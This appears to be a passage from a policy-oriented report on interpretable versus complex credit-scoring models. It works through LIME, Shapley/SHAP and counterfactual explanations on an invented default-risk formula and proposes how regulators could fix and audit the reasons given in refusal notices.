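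| Dataset (AUC) | Linear | Additive | Best of all methods | Additive model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines (HELOC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.005 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.014 |
| Onset of diabetes | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.005 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.011 |
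| Use of coupons by drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |

On home equity loans, the best method correctly ranks only two more pairs of borrowers per thousand than the additive model. The gap on the German credit data is larger, but smaller than the typical variation in scores between test splits. On the other three credit datasets, most of the linear model's shortfall comes from using straight lines. On Taiwanese credit cards, it scores 0.043 below the best method, and allowing curves and interactions between pairs of variables recovers nearly all of that. A lender that finds its simple model inaccurate should therefore try an additive model before a neural network. The benchmark did not include points tables. A table that divides debt into several bands can approximate a curve, so it might do better than the linear model, but a lender would have to test that.

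Results in medicine vary more. The gaps on the two diabetes datasets are small, but on a dataset for classifying pregnant women by health risk, the best method's error was 28% lower than the additive model's (0.405 against 0.562 in log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily). A rule based on the assumption that simple models are always good enough could do real harm there.

Since 2025 the strongest competition has come from neural networks pretrained on many other tables. To make a prediction, such a model takes in a new applicant's data together with the lender's past cases and their outcomes. *TabAbax* (2026) notes that mislabeled past cases can silently make the predictions worse. The model it describes has about 29 million parameters, so nobody could print its calculation for an applicant.

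The October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a gap of 400 points means that the stronger method should win 91% of the time. On 38 classification datasets, the pretrained model LimiX-2 had 1,929 points and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,845. After tuning, XGBoost, a widely used complex model made of many decision trees, had 1,340 points, the EBM had 1,268 and the linear model had 1,027. By the Elo formula, LimiX-2 should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets, while XGBoost should beat it on only about 60%. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that a newer version of LimiX-2 led the classification ranking.

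Elo ratings ignore the margin of each win. The leaderboard also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 23% less error than the EBM and 20% less than XGBoost. These figures overstate what a firm could gain, because the best method differs between datasets and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Even so, they are much larger than the 1% reduction in error that the best method achieved on home equity loans in 2025. The pretrained models' lead also depends on the choice of datasets. On a different collection of 98 classification datasets, LimiX-2 was only 199 Elo points ahead of tuned XGBoost, compared with 589 on the first collection.

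*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models, focusing on additive ones, and Billa et al. regard its results as strong evidence against a general trade-off. The 2025 figures support that view for consumer credit. The 2026 leaderboard contradicts it across tabular data overall, and the pretrained models may since have widened the gap on credit too. A general ban on complex models would therefore reduce performance only a little in some fields but considerably in others.

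### Where readable models run out

A points table needs inputs that each mean something on their own, and a single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound does not. Points tables also suit language poorly, because one that scores individual words would give the same total to "the tenant paid the landlord" and "the landlord paid the tenant".

Rudin describes a partial solution for images, a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and these resemblances determine the answer. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a neural network still calculates each resemblance, so a person can follow only the last step. The system therefore remains a complex model under the definition used here.

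A firm can sometimes turn text into a table and then apply a simple model to it. The New York project extracted inputs from free-text repair tickets and trained sparse models on them. A lender could use a language model to count missed payments in bank statements, then apply a points table to the count. The language model's work would remain unexplained, but the applicant could check the count against her own statements.

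Additive models can also become too large to read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls them highly interpretable only "if they are adequately simple". A model with 300 inputs has 300 curves, which would take a reader five hours at one minute each. It also has 44,850 possible pairs of inputs, any of which could have its own surface. If there are more than two possible outcomes, each input may need a curve for every outcome. A rule that accepts "additive models" should therefore limit their size, for example to 15 curves and three pairs, or require the developer to show that the intended readers can recompute a score.

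### Testing a complex model against a simple challenger

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule is easier to enforce, because a developer can't prove that a good simple model doesn't exist, only that serious attempts to build one have failed.

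According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, insurance supervisors similarly suggest in international guidance that insurers could consider simpler models where risks are high, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The second option is often more useful, because if the complex model does better, the firm can look for the pattern behind the improvement and add it to the simple model as another line or curve.

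For the comparison to be fair, both models should have the same inputs and similar time for tuning, and a reviewer should be free to improve the simple one. A developer who wants to sell a neural network has little reason to build a strong simple model, and Rudin objects to comparisons between a 1984 tree algorithm and a modern network. Billa et al. found no stable ranking among interpretable methods for classification, so the failure of one decision tree is weak evidence that other interpretable models would fail. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, moving up through additive models, and measuring the gain at each step.

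Both models must also use the same training cases and the same test cases, and neither developer may have used the test cases before. For a lender, the best test is on later loans, for example training on loans from 2022 and 2023 and testing on those from 2024. Even this test does not cover rejected applicants, because the lender knows only whether the people it accepted repaid.

Suppose the test covers 10,000 borrowers, and the two models make the following mistakes (the numbers are invented):

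| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a borrower who defaults | 400 | 420 |
| Refuses a borrower who repays | 800 | 730 |
| All errors | 1,200 | 1,150 |

The complex model makes 50 fewer errors, an advantage of 0.5 percentage points. To see whether that could be luck, the reviewer needs a confidence interval for the difference that accounts for both models having judged the same people. Suppose both models are wrong about 1,000 borrowers, only the simple one about another 200, and only the complex one about another 150. The 1,000 shared errors cancel out. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(200 + 150) / 10,000, or 0.19 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.87. If the reviewer treated the results as if they came from two separate groups of borrowers, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, and the advantage would seem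 to be within the range of chance. For AUC, the reviewer can get a similar interval by repeatedly drawing borrowers at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time.

The total also doesn't show which types of error each model makes. In this example, the complex model approves 20 more bad loans and wrongly refuses 70 fewer people. If a bad loan costs more than 3.5 times as much as a wrong refusal, the simple model is the better choice. The reviewer should then calculate the confidence interval for the difference in cost, which will often be wider because a few bad loans can account for most of the difference. A lender that counts only its own lost profit will value a wrong refusal at less than the refused person would, so the rule should specify whose costs count. A later section covers how to put a money value on the gap.

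The rule should also set, before testing, how large an advantage justifies a complex model. If the required margin were 0.5 percentage points, an interval from 0.13 to 0.87 would not show whether the advantage was large enough. When the result is inconclusive and the decisions seriously affect people, the simple model is the sensible default, because the developer who wants an exception is also the one who can collect more data.

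## Giving the reasons for one decision of a complex model

A lender that keeps a complex model still has to tell refused applicants why they were refused. It can't get the reasons by inspecting the model, so it needs an after-the-fact explanation. The common methods all change some of an applicant's inputs, run the model again and record the effect on the output. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarize the results, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

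A small invented model makes this easy to check by hand. It predicts the risk of default in percent:

risk = 5 + 5L + 5D + 20LD + 10M

L is 1 for an applicant with a low income, D is 1 for high debt and M is 1 for a missed payment. Otherwise each is 0. The term 20LD adds 20 points only if income is low and debt is high. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is 25% or more.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
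|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 5%, approve | 15%, approve |
| Low income only | 10%, approve | 20%, approve |
| High debt only | 10%, approve | 20%, approve |
| Low income and high debt | 35%, refuse | 45%, refuse |

Suppose an applicant has a low income, high debt and a missed payment. Her risk is 45%, and the lender refuses her. The lender refuses everyone with both a low income and high debt, and nobody else, so a missed payment raises the risk by 10 percentage points but never changes a decision. A real lender would have no such table. Its model might have hundreds of inputs, and the lender would see only one output for each version of an application it tried.

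### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), published in 2016, imitates how the complex model treats applications similar to one applicant's. The software generates many altered copies of her application and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The copies most similar to her application count more in the fit. The explanation consists of the points this formula gives each input.

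Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight versions of an application. If the software counts all eight equally, the best-fitting sum is 15L + 15D + 10M. If it counts only the original and the three copies that differ from it in one input, the sum is −15 + 25L + 25D + 10M. Low income therefore adds either 15 or 25 points, depending on how wide a neighborhood the software uses.

Neither sum can reproduce the joint effect of income and debt in every case. The wide version predicts a risk of 25% for an applicant with high debt, a missed payment and a good income, which would mean refusal, but the model gives her 20% and the lender approves her. The narrow version is exact for the four cases it was fitted to, but it gives an applicant with no problems a risk of −15%.

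On similar grounds, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo rejected LIME as a way to explain credit refusals. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that the refused applicant and the approved one she is compared with may be far apart, and a straight-line formula may not fit the model well over that distance.

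When a model has many inputs, LIME has to draw its altered copies at random, so two runs can give different reasons for the same refusal. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gave LIME the lowest rating for stability, 1 out of 5, partly for this reason. The ratings are judgments based on the literature, which the researchers drafted with ChatGPT and then revised, but a lender can check for the problem by running LIME twice. Drawing more copies reduces the variation but doesn't determine how wide the neighborhood should be.

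### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. When they are used to explain a credit refusal, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's risk and that of a comparison applicant.

The gap between the refused applicant and someone who has none of the three problems is 45 − 5 = 40 points. The comparison applicant can be turned into the refused one by switching one input at a time, in six possible orders, and each input's share of the gap is its average effect across those orders. Switching to a low income adds 5 points if debt is still low, but 25 if debt is already high. Income comes before debt in three orders and after it in the other three, so its share is (3 × 5 + 3 × 25) / 6 = 15 points. Debt's share is also 15.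 The missed payment adds 10 in any order, so the three shares add up to the full 40 points.

For any number of inputs n, the share of input k is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and all others have the comparison applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. For income, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only debt, 1/6 when S contains only the missed payment and 1/3 when S contains both. Income's share is therefore 5/3 + 25/6 + 5/6 + 25/3 = 15.

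The wide version of LIME gave the same 15, 15 and 10, but only because no more than two inputs interact in this model. The two methods usually disagree on more complicated models.

Shapley set a few conditions and proved that only this way of dividing the total meets them all. For example, an input that never affects the output gets nothing, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't show that half of the 20 joint points really belong to income. The equal split is a convention, and it can affect which reasons appear in a notice that has room for only a few.

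The amount of computation also grows quickly, because n inputs require 2ⁿ runs of the model. Three inputs need 8 runs, 20 need about a million and 30 about a billion. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 inputs manageable. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, is a family of methods for larger models. It usually compares the applicant with an average over many people rather than with one person. A version called Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. Tree SHAP is faster because it uses the branches of decision trees, so it works only on models built from them. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP their top ratings for naming the right inputs, but warned that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful than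 an exact calculation.

### Choosing the comparison applicant

Even exact Shapley values depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The shares below are in percentage points of risk, and all of them explain the same refusal by the same model.

| Comparison applicant | Her risk | Share of low income | Share of high debt | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 5% | 15 | 15 | 10 |
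| Low income only | 10% | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Low income and a missed payment | 20% | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| High debt and a missed payment | 20% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the two applicants at 20% | 20% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

If the comparison applicant also has a low income, income is not among the reasons, because the two applicants don't differ on it. Yet with a higher income, the refused applicant would have had a risk of 20% and received the loan. A lender that preferred not to mention income could choose low-income comparison applicants and still do the arithmetic correctly.

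If she is instead compared with people who narrowly passed, the missed payment drops out because here they all have one, and an equal mix of them leaves the two problems that led to the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparisons close to the approval line, since the notice should show where an applicant fell short of the standard for approval. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but Nair and colleagues' example used a much stronger applicant for comparison, with a default risk of 1.6% when the cutoff was 25%. They also report that lenders commonly compare against the best or nearly the best value of every input, which makes almost any weakness look like a reason for refusal.

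Even among applicants near the line, the mix of people affects the shares. If four out of five applicants who narrowly passed had low incomes, the shares would be 5 points for income and 20 for debt. Debt would look four times as important, although fixing either problem would lower the refused applicant's risk by the same 25 points.

A simulation suggests that, in realistic credit files, the choice of comparison group often changes the main reason given for a refusal, and affects it much more than errors in the model do. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compared each refused applicant with 50 people just inside the approval line. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant in the model's own trees, instead of a random 50, changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Using the true risk formula instead of the trained model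 changed it for only about 7%.

They describe one applicant, whom they picked because her case was extreme. She had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her card limit. When she was compared with the random group, late payments were the main reason, and her card use counted slightly in her favor. Card use became the main reason when she was compared with the similar group, because everyone in it had also paid late but used, on average, only 27% of their limits.

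Regulation B doesn't specify which narrowly approved applicants a lender should compare a rejected applicant with when giving reasons for the rejection. The lender can therefore influence the reasons by choosing the comparison group, without changing the decision.

### Related inputs and impossible applicants

Credit files often contain several measures of the same thing. Suppose training had spread the effect of high debt evenly over three fields: total debt, card balance and the percentage of the card limit in use. Compared with an applicant with no problems, each field would get 5 points. The missed payment, with 10 points, would outrank each of them, so a notice with two reasons would list low income and the missed payment but not debt. If the lender calculated one share for the three fields together, debt would again get 15 points and outrank the missed payment.

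Switching related fields one at a time also creates impossible applicants. Suppose the refused applicant owes $9,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the comparison applicant owes $1,000 on the same limit. The software may then run the model on someone who owes $9,000 of $10,000 but uses only 10% of her limit. The model's output for her may be nonsense because the training data contained nobody like her. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always switching balance, limit and percentage used together. They did not check whether combinations of values from different groups of fields, such as a very short credit history with a long record of late payments, were plausible.

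Another remedy is to fill in each missing input with values typical of people who share the applicant's other inputs. This makes the combinations realistic, but the method can attribute part of the decision to an input that the model ignores. If a postcode always revealed whether someone had a low income, postcode and income would get equal shares of the credit, even if the model used only income. A lender that then named the postcode as a reason would be describing a pattern among its customers rather than how its model works, and might breach Regulation B's requirement of accurate reasons.

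### Counterfactual explanations

Software finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change that would bring the applicant's risk below the cutoff. In the invented model, removing low income or high debt lowers the risk to 20% and leads to approval. Removing the missed payment lowers it only to 35%, which is still above the cutoff. If the applicant settled that payment because an attribution had named it, the lender would refuse her again.

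She has two equally short counterfactuals, so someone must decide which to send. Comparing the actual amounts doesn't settle the choice, because the smallest change depends on how the software measures change. Suppose she earns $24,000 a year and needs $27,000 to count as having a good income, while she owes $10,000 and needs to get down to $8,000. Reducing her debt is the smaller change in dollars ($2,000 against $3,000), but raising her income is the smaller change in percent (12.5% against 20%). The program DiCE searches for several varied counterfactuals at once, but Sovrano and colleagues note that it starts from random points, so it can return different ones on another run. Sending both changes would be more useful to this applicant than letting the software choose.

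The search needs further limits, because a small change to the inputs may be impossible in practice. A plausible counterfactual describes a person who could exist, so the debt must be consistent with the percentage of the card limit in use. An actionable one asks only for changes that the applicant can make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a 55-year-old who would have received the loan at 50. She can't become younger, but she may be able to cancel her credit cards. But she would need the counterfactual about age to challenge the decision as discriminatory. A rule that allows only actionable counterfactuals would exclude it, so a lender should search without that limit when the explanation is meant to help someone contest a decision.

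Finding an actionable path is hard on realistic models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, to test commercial tools on American credit data. They asked companies to find changes, preferably no more than four per person, that would get each of 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. The results for three of the models were as follows.

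| Model | Average number of changes per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but each applicant needed an average of 235 changes. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each usually has only a small effect, so there may be no short list of realistic changes that would lead to approval, especially for an applicant far above the cutoff. A rule that requires such a list for every refusal would push lenders to give unrealistic advice.

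Even a realistic path may not lead to the predicted result. The model's output shows the effect of changing one input while the rest stay the same, but people rarely change only one thing. An applicant advised to pay off her credit cards may take out a personal loan to do it, as Blattner and Spiess point out, and the new loan could cancel much of the benefit.

### From attributions to the reasons in a notice

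An American lender typically has to reduce all this to no more than four reasons. It discards the inputs that helped the applicant, groups related inputs among the rest, ranks the groups and translates the largest into standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "length of employment". It must also add reasons from outside the model, such as a policy of refusing anyone with a bankruptcy on file.

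Nair and colleagues show why grouping matters, using simulated data on 50,000 customers and a neural network with ten inputs. For one refused applicant with a default risk of 86%, the four largest contributions were accounts at least 30 days late (31.3% of the gap), the amount past due (28.9%), the age of her oldest credit (26.5%) and accounts at least 60 days late (16.6%). Contributions can add up to more than 100% because other inputs count in her favor. In a notice listing these four reasons, three would have been about paying late.

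After grouping, late payments accounted for 75.7% of the gap, slightly less than the sum of the three separate figures, and credit age accounted for 30.2%, more than before. The lender therefore has to run the calculation on whole groups rather than add up the results for single fields. Sudjianto and Burakov give the same warning about Tree SHAP.

A group can also be too broad to help. If "card debt" gets a large share, the applicant can't tell whether her balance is too high or her limit too low, and she would respond differently to each. After ranking the groups, the lender should look for the specific field that makes the most difference.

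The equal split of joint effects matters more when a notice lists only a few reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the risk score by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units to each joint factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and credit applications. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

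Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fails in others, so neither this ranking nor one based on Shapley values is safe to use on its own. Suppose a penalty applies if an applicant has paid late on either of two cards, and she has paid late on both. Correcting the record for one card would leave the penalty in place, so neither card would appear as a reason, whereas Shapley values would divide the penalty between them.

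Lenders can prevent some absurd reasons by constraining the model when they build it. If predicted risk fell as late payments rose, a notice might have to list too few late payments as a reason. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network in which six inputs, including late payments, could change predicted risk only in the expected direction. On simulated test data, it ranked customers slightly better than an unconstrained network, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787.

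### How the tools performed on credit models

Blattner and Spiess also asked five companies to name the four main drivers of each refusal and built four more tools from open-source software. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Since nobody knew the true drivers of the complex models' refusals, the researchers used two indirect tests.

They first looked for a second applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. They then changed the first applicant's four inputs, mostly in her favor, and checked whether the model would approve her. The figures below are averages for complex models.

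| Test | SHAP, ranked by how much each input raised the risk | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model approves (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refused applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance, but part of this poor result may come from how the tools ranked inputs. Two of the three LIME tools ranked them by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could list a long credit history as a reason for refusing an applicant even though it had helped her. Two SHAP tools ranked inputs the same way, and on average the model approved about a fifth of the similar applicants they led to, compared with 4% for the other SHAP tools. On the logistic regression, which is close to the straight-line formula that LIME fits, LIME did better than SHAP in the second test (16%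 against 9%) but still worse in the first (18% against 9%).

Even the best SHAP tools often disagreed. For the same applicant and complex model, two of them shared an average of only 1.8 of their four drivers. Grouping inputs by type of information, such as credit limit or severe late payments, raised this to about 2.3. A SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared only about 0.35 of four drivers, according to a calculation from the published averages. A refused applicant could therefore receive mostly different reasons if her lender switched to another supplier's explanation tool, even though nothing about her or the model had changed.

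The researchers couldn't test whether lenders accurately translate drivers into reason codes, the last step of writing a notice, because the data provider had hidden the names of some inputs. Compressing hundreds of inputs into four phrases could introduce errors even if the drivers are identified correctly.

### What a rule should fix in advance

International guidance for insurance supervisors, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize it, says that firms could be allowed to use complex systems if they also use tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", whose limits it acknowledges. Because the two methods rarely agreed on credit models, a rule should name one. Exact Shapley values for no more than about 20 groups of inputs are a sensible default, because they need no random sampling of combinations and the shares add up to the gap. The rule should count only inputs that raised the risk. It should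 also specify the scale, because many lenders work with the logarithm of the odds of default instead of percentages, which raises the missed payment's share of the gap to an applicant with no problems from 25% to about 30%.

The comparison group should be applicants who narrowly passed, for example everyone in the previous quarter whose risk was less than five points below the cutoff. The lender should use the same group for every refusal and keep a copy, so that an auditor can recalculate the reasons. The lender should not be allowed to pick people who resemble the applicant, because the reasons would then leave out any problems they share with her.

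A maximum number of reasons is useful, but an exact number would force lenders to pad the list for some applicants. The rule could require lenders to list up to four groups, each responsible for at least a tenth of the gap. To deal with joint effects, it could also require them to name any group if changing that group alone to match a typical member of the comparison group would have led to approval. In the invented model, this would bring low income back into the notice even if everyone in the comparison group had a low income, provided that the rule defined "typical" from all approved applicants in that case. For applicants close to the cutoff, many groups may qualify, so the rule must state which take priority.

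Finally, the lender should group related inputs before it makes any decisions, and explain to a supervisor why each input belongs in its group. If it could change the groups after seeing the results, it could split a reason it would rather not disclose into parts too small to report.

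## Testing whether the stated reasons are true

Fixing the method in advance stops a lender from shaping its reasons after a decision, but it doesn't make those reasons correct. Regulation B and the Court of Justice both require accuracy but set no test for it. An auditor who can run the lender's model can still test a stated reason, because the reason implies something about how the model behaves. If high debt was a main reason for a refusal, the predicted risk should normally fall when the auditor lowers the debt figure and changes nothing else.

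### Deleting the named inputs

The most direct test is to replace the inputs named in the notice with neutral values, such as those of a typical approved applicant, and measure how far the predicted risk falls. A large fall supports the notice. The auditor can also keep the named inputs and replace all the others. The risk should then stay high if the named inputs account for the refusal. Researchers call the first measure comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

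They can favor different notices. In the invented model from the previous section,

risk = 5 + 5L + 5D + 20LD + 10M

where L is low income, D is high debt and M is a missed payment. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is 25% or more, and an applicant with all three problems has a risk of 45%. Suppose the auditor compares two possible notices to her, and deletes a problem by setting it to 0.

| Reasons in the notice | Risk after deleting them | Fall | Risk if only they remain | Fall |
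|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | 15% | 30 points | 35% | 10 points |
| Low income and missed payment | 10% | 35 points | 20% | 25 points |

The notice that cites low income and high debt is the better one, because only that combination leads to refusal. Deletion ranks the notice that mentions the missed payment higher, because removing the reasons it cites lowers the risk more. This ranking is misleading because removing low income already eliminates the 20 points that low income and high debt add jointly, so removing high debt as well lowers the risk only a little further.

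A third measure, infidelity, tests the size of each share. The auditor makes changes to the application, compares the fall in risk that the attribution predicts with the actual fall, and averages the squared errors. For this applicant, Shapley values gave the three problems 15, 15 and 10 points, while the narrow version of LIME gave them 25, 25 and 10. If the auditor removes one problem at a time, LIME's predictions are exact and Shapley's are 10 points too low for income and for debt. If she tries all seven combinations of the three problems, Shapley's average squared error is 57 and LIME's is 114. The auditor can therefore determine which method scores better by choosing which changes to test.

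Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies the claim being made about the model, the changes to the input that test it, and how to combine the results. For a refusal notice, a sensible claim is that the named problems are enough for a refusal and that correcting them would lead to approval. The notice naming income and debt meets both conditions. The other notice fails because an applicant with only a low income and a missed payment has a risk of 20% and gets the loan.

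Very few notices from a realistic complex model would pass such a strict test. In Blattner and Spiess's study, changing the inputs named by even the better SHAP tools got only 13% of refused applicants approved, compared with 2% for random inputs. The test should therefore require the named inputs to do clearly better than the same number of inputs drawn at random.

The main weakness of deletion is that it can create applicants unlike any in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of the changes within a stated tolerance and the model's training data included inputs altered in the same way. A credit model trained only on complete files fails the second condition when an auditor blanks out the debt field. She can reduce the problem by replacing the debt field and related fields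 with values from the same real applicant.

Some suppliers may offer the simpler check that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's risk and the comparison applicant's. This proves little, because methods designed to add up pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. SHAP is one of these methods, and it can still do poorly when researchers measure real effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The correlation for importance was only about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, and there was no significant correlation for direction. Those features are very different from the fields of a loan application, so the figures don't carry over to credit, but they show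 why a supplier should measure faithfulness for each use.

### Scrambling the model

If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the auditor destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network classifying an image. They replaced each network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another starting at the output end, and recomputed the maps at each step.

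Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output, changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network, hardly changed even when the whole network consisted of random numbers. They still looked convincing because they mostly traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures.

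The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers. But the map no longer showed whether each pixel counted for or against the label, and its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. The test should therefore have a numerical pass mark, such as a rank correlation close to zero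 after scrambling, calculated with the pixels' signs kept. Researchers still use versions of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports an absolute rank correlation, which ignores sign, between maps before and after scrambling.

Scrambling the parameters can expose a method that ignores the model, but it can't show that a method is right, because an attribution with every sign reversed would also change. The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on specially built tasks, and guided backpropagation passed.

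### Planting a known reason

The 2021 researchers used another kind of test for those tasks. Nobody knows the true reasons for most complex models' outputs, so they built models whose reasons they did know. Each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one model to identify the shape and another the digit, then checked whether each model's saliency map highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps produced by plain gradients and by guided backpropagation both did.

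An auditor can do the same with loan applications. She replaces the real outcomes in the lender's data with invented ones that depend only on one input, such as the length of the credit history. She then trains the same type of model on them and runs the lender's explanation tool. Before judging the tool, she has to vary the credit history and the other inputs herself to confirm that the model learned this rule and didn't rely on a related field such as age. A reasonable pass mark would be that the tool ranks credit history first for at least 95% of refusals, and rarely does so for a second model trained on outcomes unrelated to credit history.

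This is the only test here that compares an explanation with a known answer, but that answer is for a different model. A tool that finds one strong planted reason may miss several weak ones that act together. The auditor should therefore also plant joint effects and related inputs, since those caused most of the problems described in the previous section.

### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is to run the explanation tool again on the same application and the same model, which exposes the random variation in LIME and Kernel SHAP. The auditor could require that 99 of 100 repeats produce the same reasons for the notice. She can also make a trivial change, such as adding a dollar of debt, and check that the reasons stay the same unless the model's output jumps. A tool that gave high debt as the reason for every applicant would pass both tests, so stability is worth requiring only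 alongside a test of faithfulness.

Repeating the explanation after retraining is a much harder test. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance across the whole model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information. Some training runs then produce a model that relies more on income, and others produce one that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by declaring the two inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

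Rankings of inputs by importance were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the importance of each input across them, treating interchangeable inputs as ties. This cut the rate of reversed rankings to below 1%. The average is useful to a supervisor who wants to know which information matters for this kind of model, but it may not describe the one model that refused a particular applicant. In the applicant's notice, the lender should explain the model it used and group related inputs, so that income and the ratio count as one reason.

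### Comparing methods

Many practitioners check an explanation by computing another one. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and the direction of their effects. They generally didn't compare the raw values, which mean different things in different methods.

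The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

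Of 14 practitioners who had met such conflicts at work, half said they relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favorite method, and 36% said they had no way to resolve them. Only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

An auditor might require two methods to share at least three of their four main reasons. The better SHAP tools in Blattner and Spiess's study would fail this test on average, but the failure wouldn't show which of them was wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that the reasons are true. In Krishna and colleagues' results, some pairs of gradient-based methods agreed consistently, perhaps because they make similar calculations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust how much methods disagree when building a model. If a lender presented matching explanations from such a model, the match would show only that this training had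 worked. Comparing methods is therefore best used to pick out cases for closer testing.

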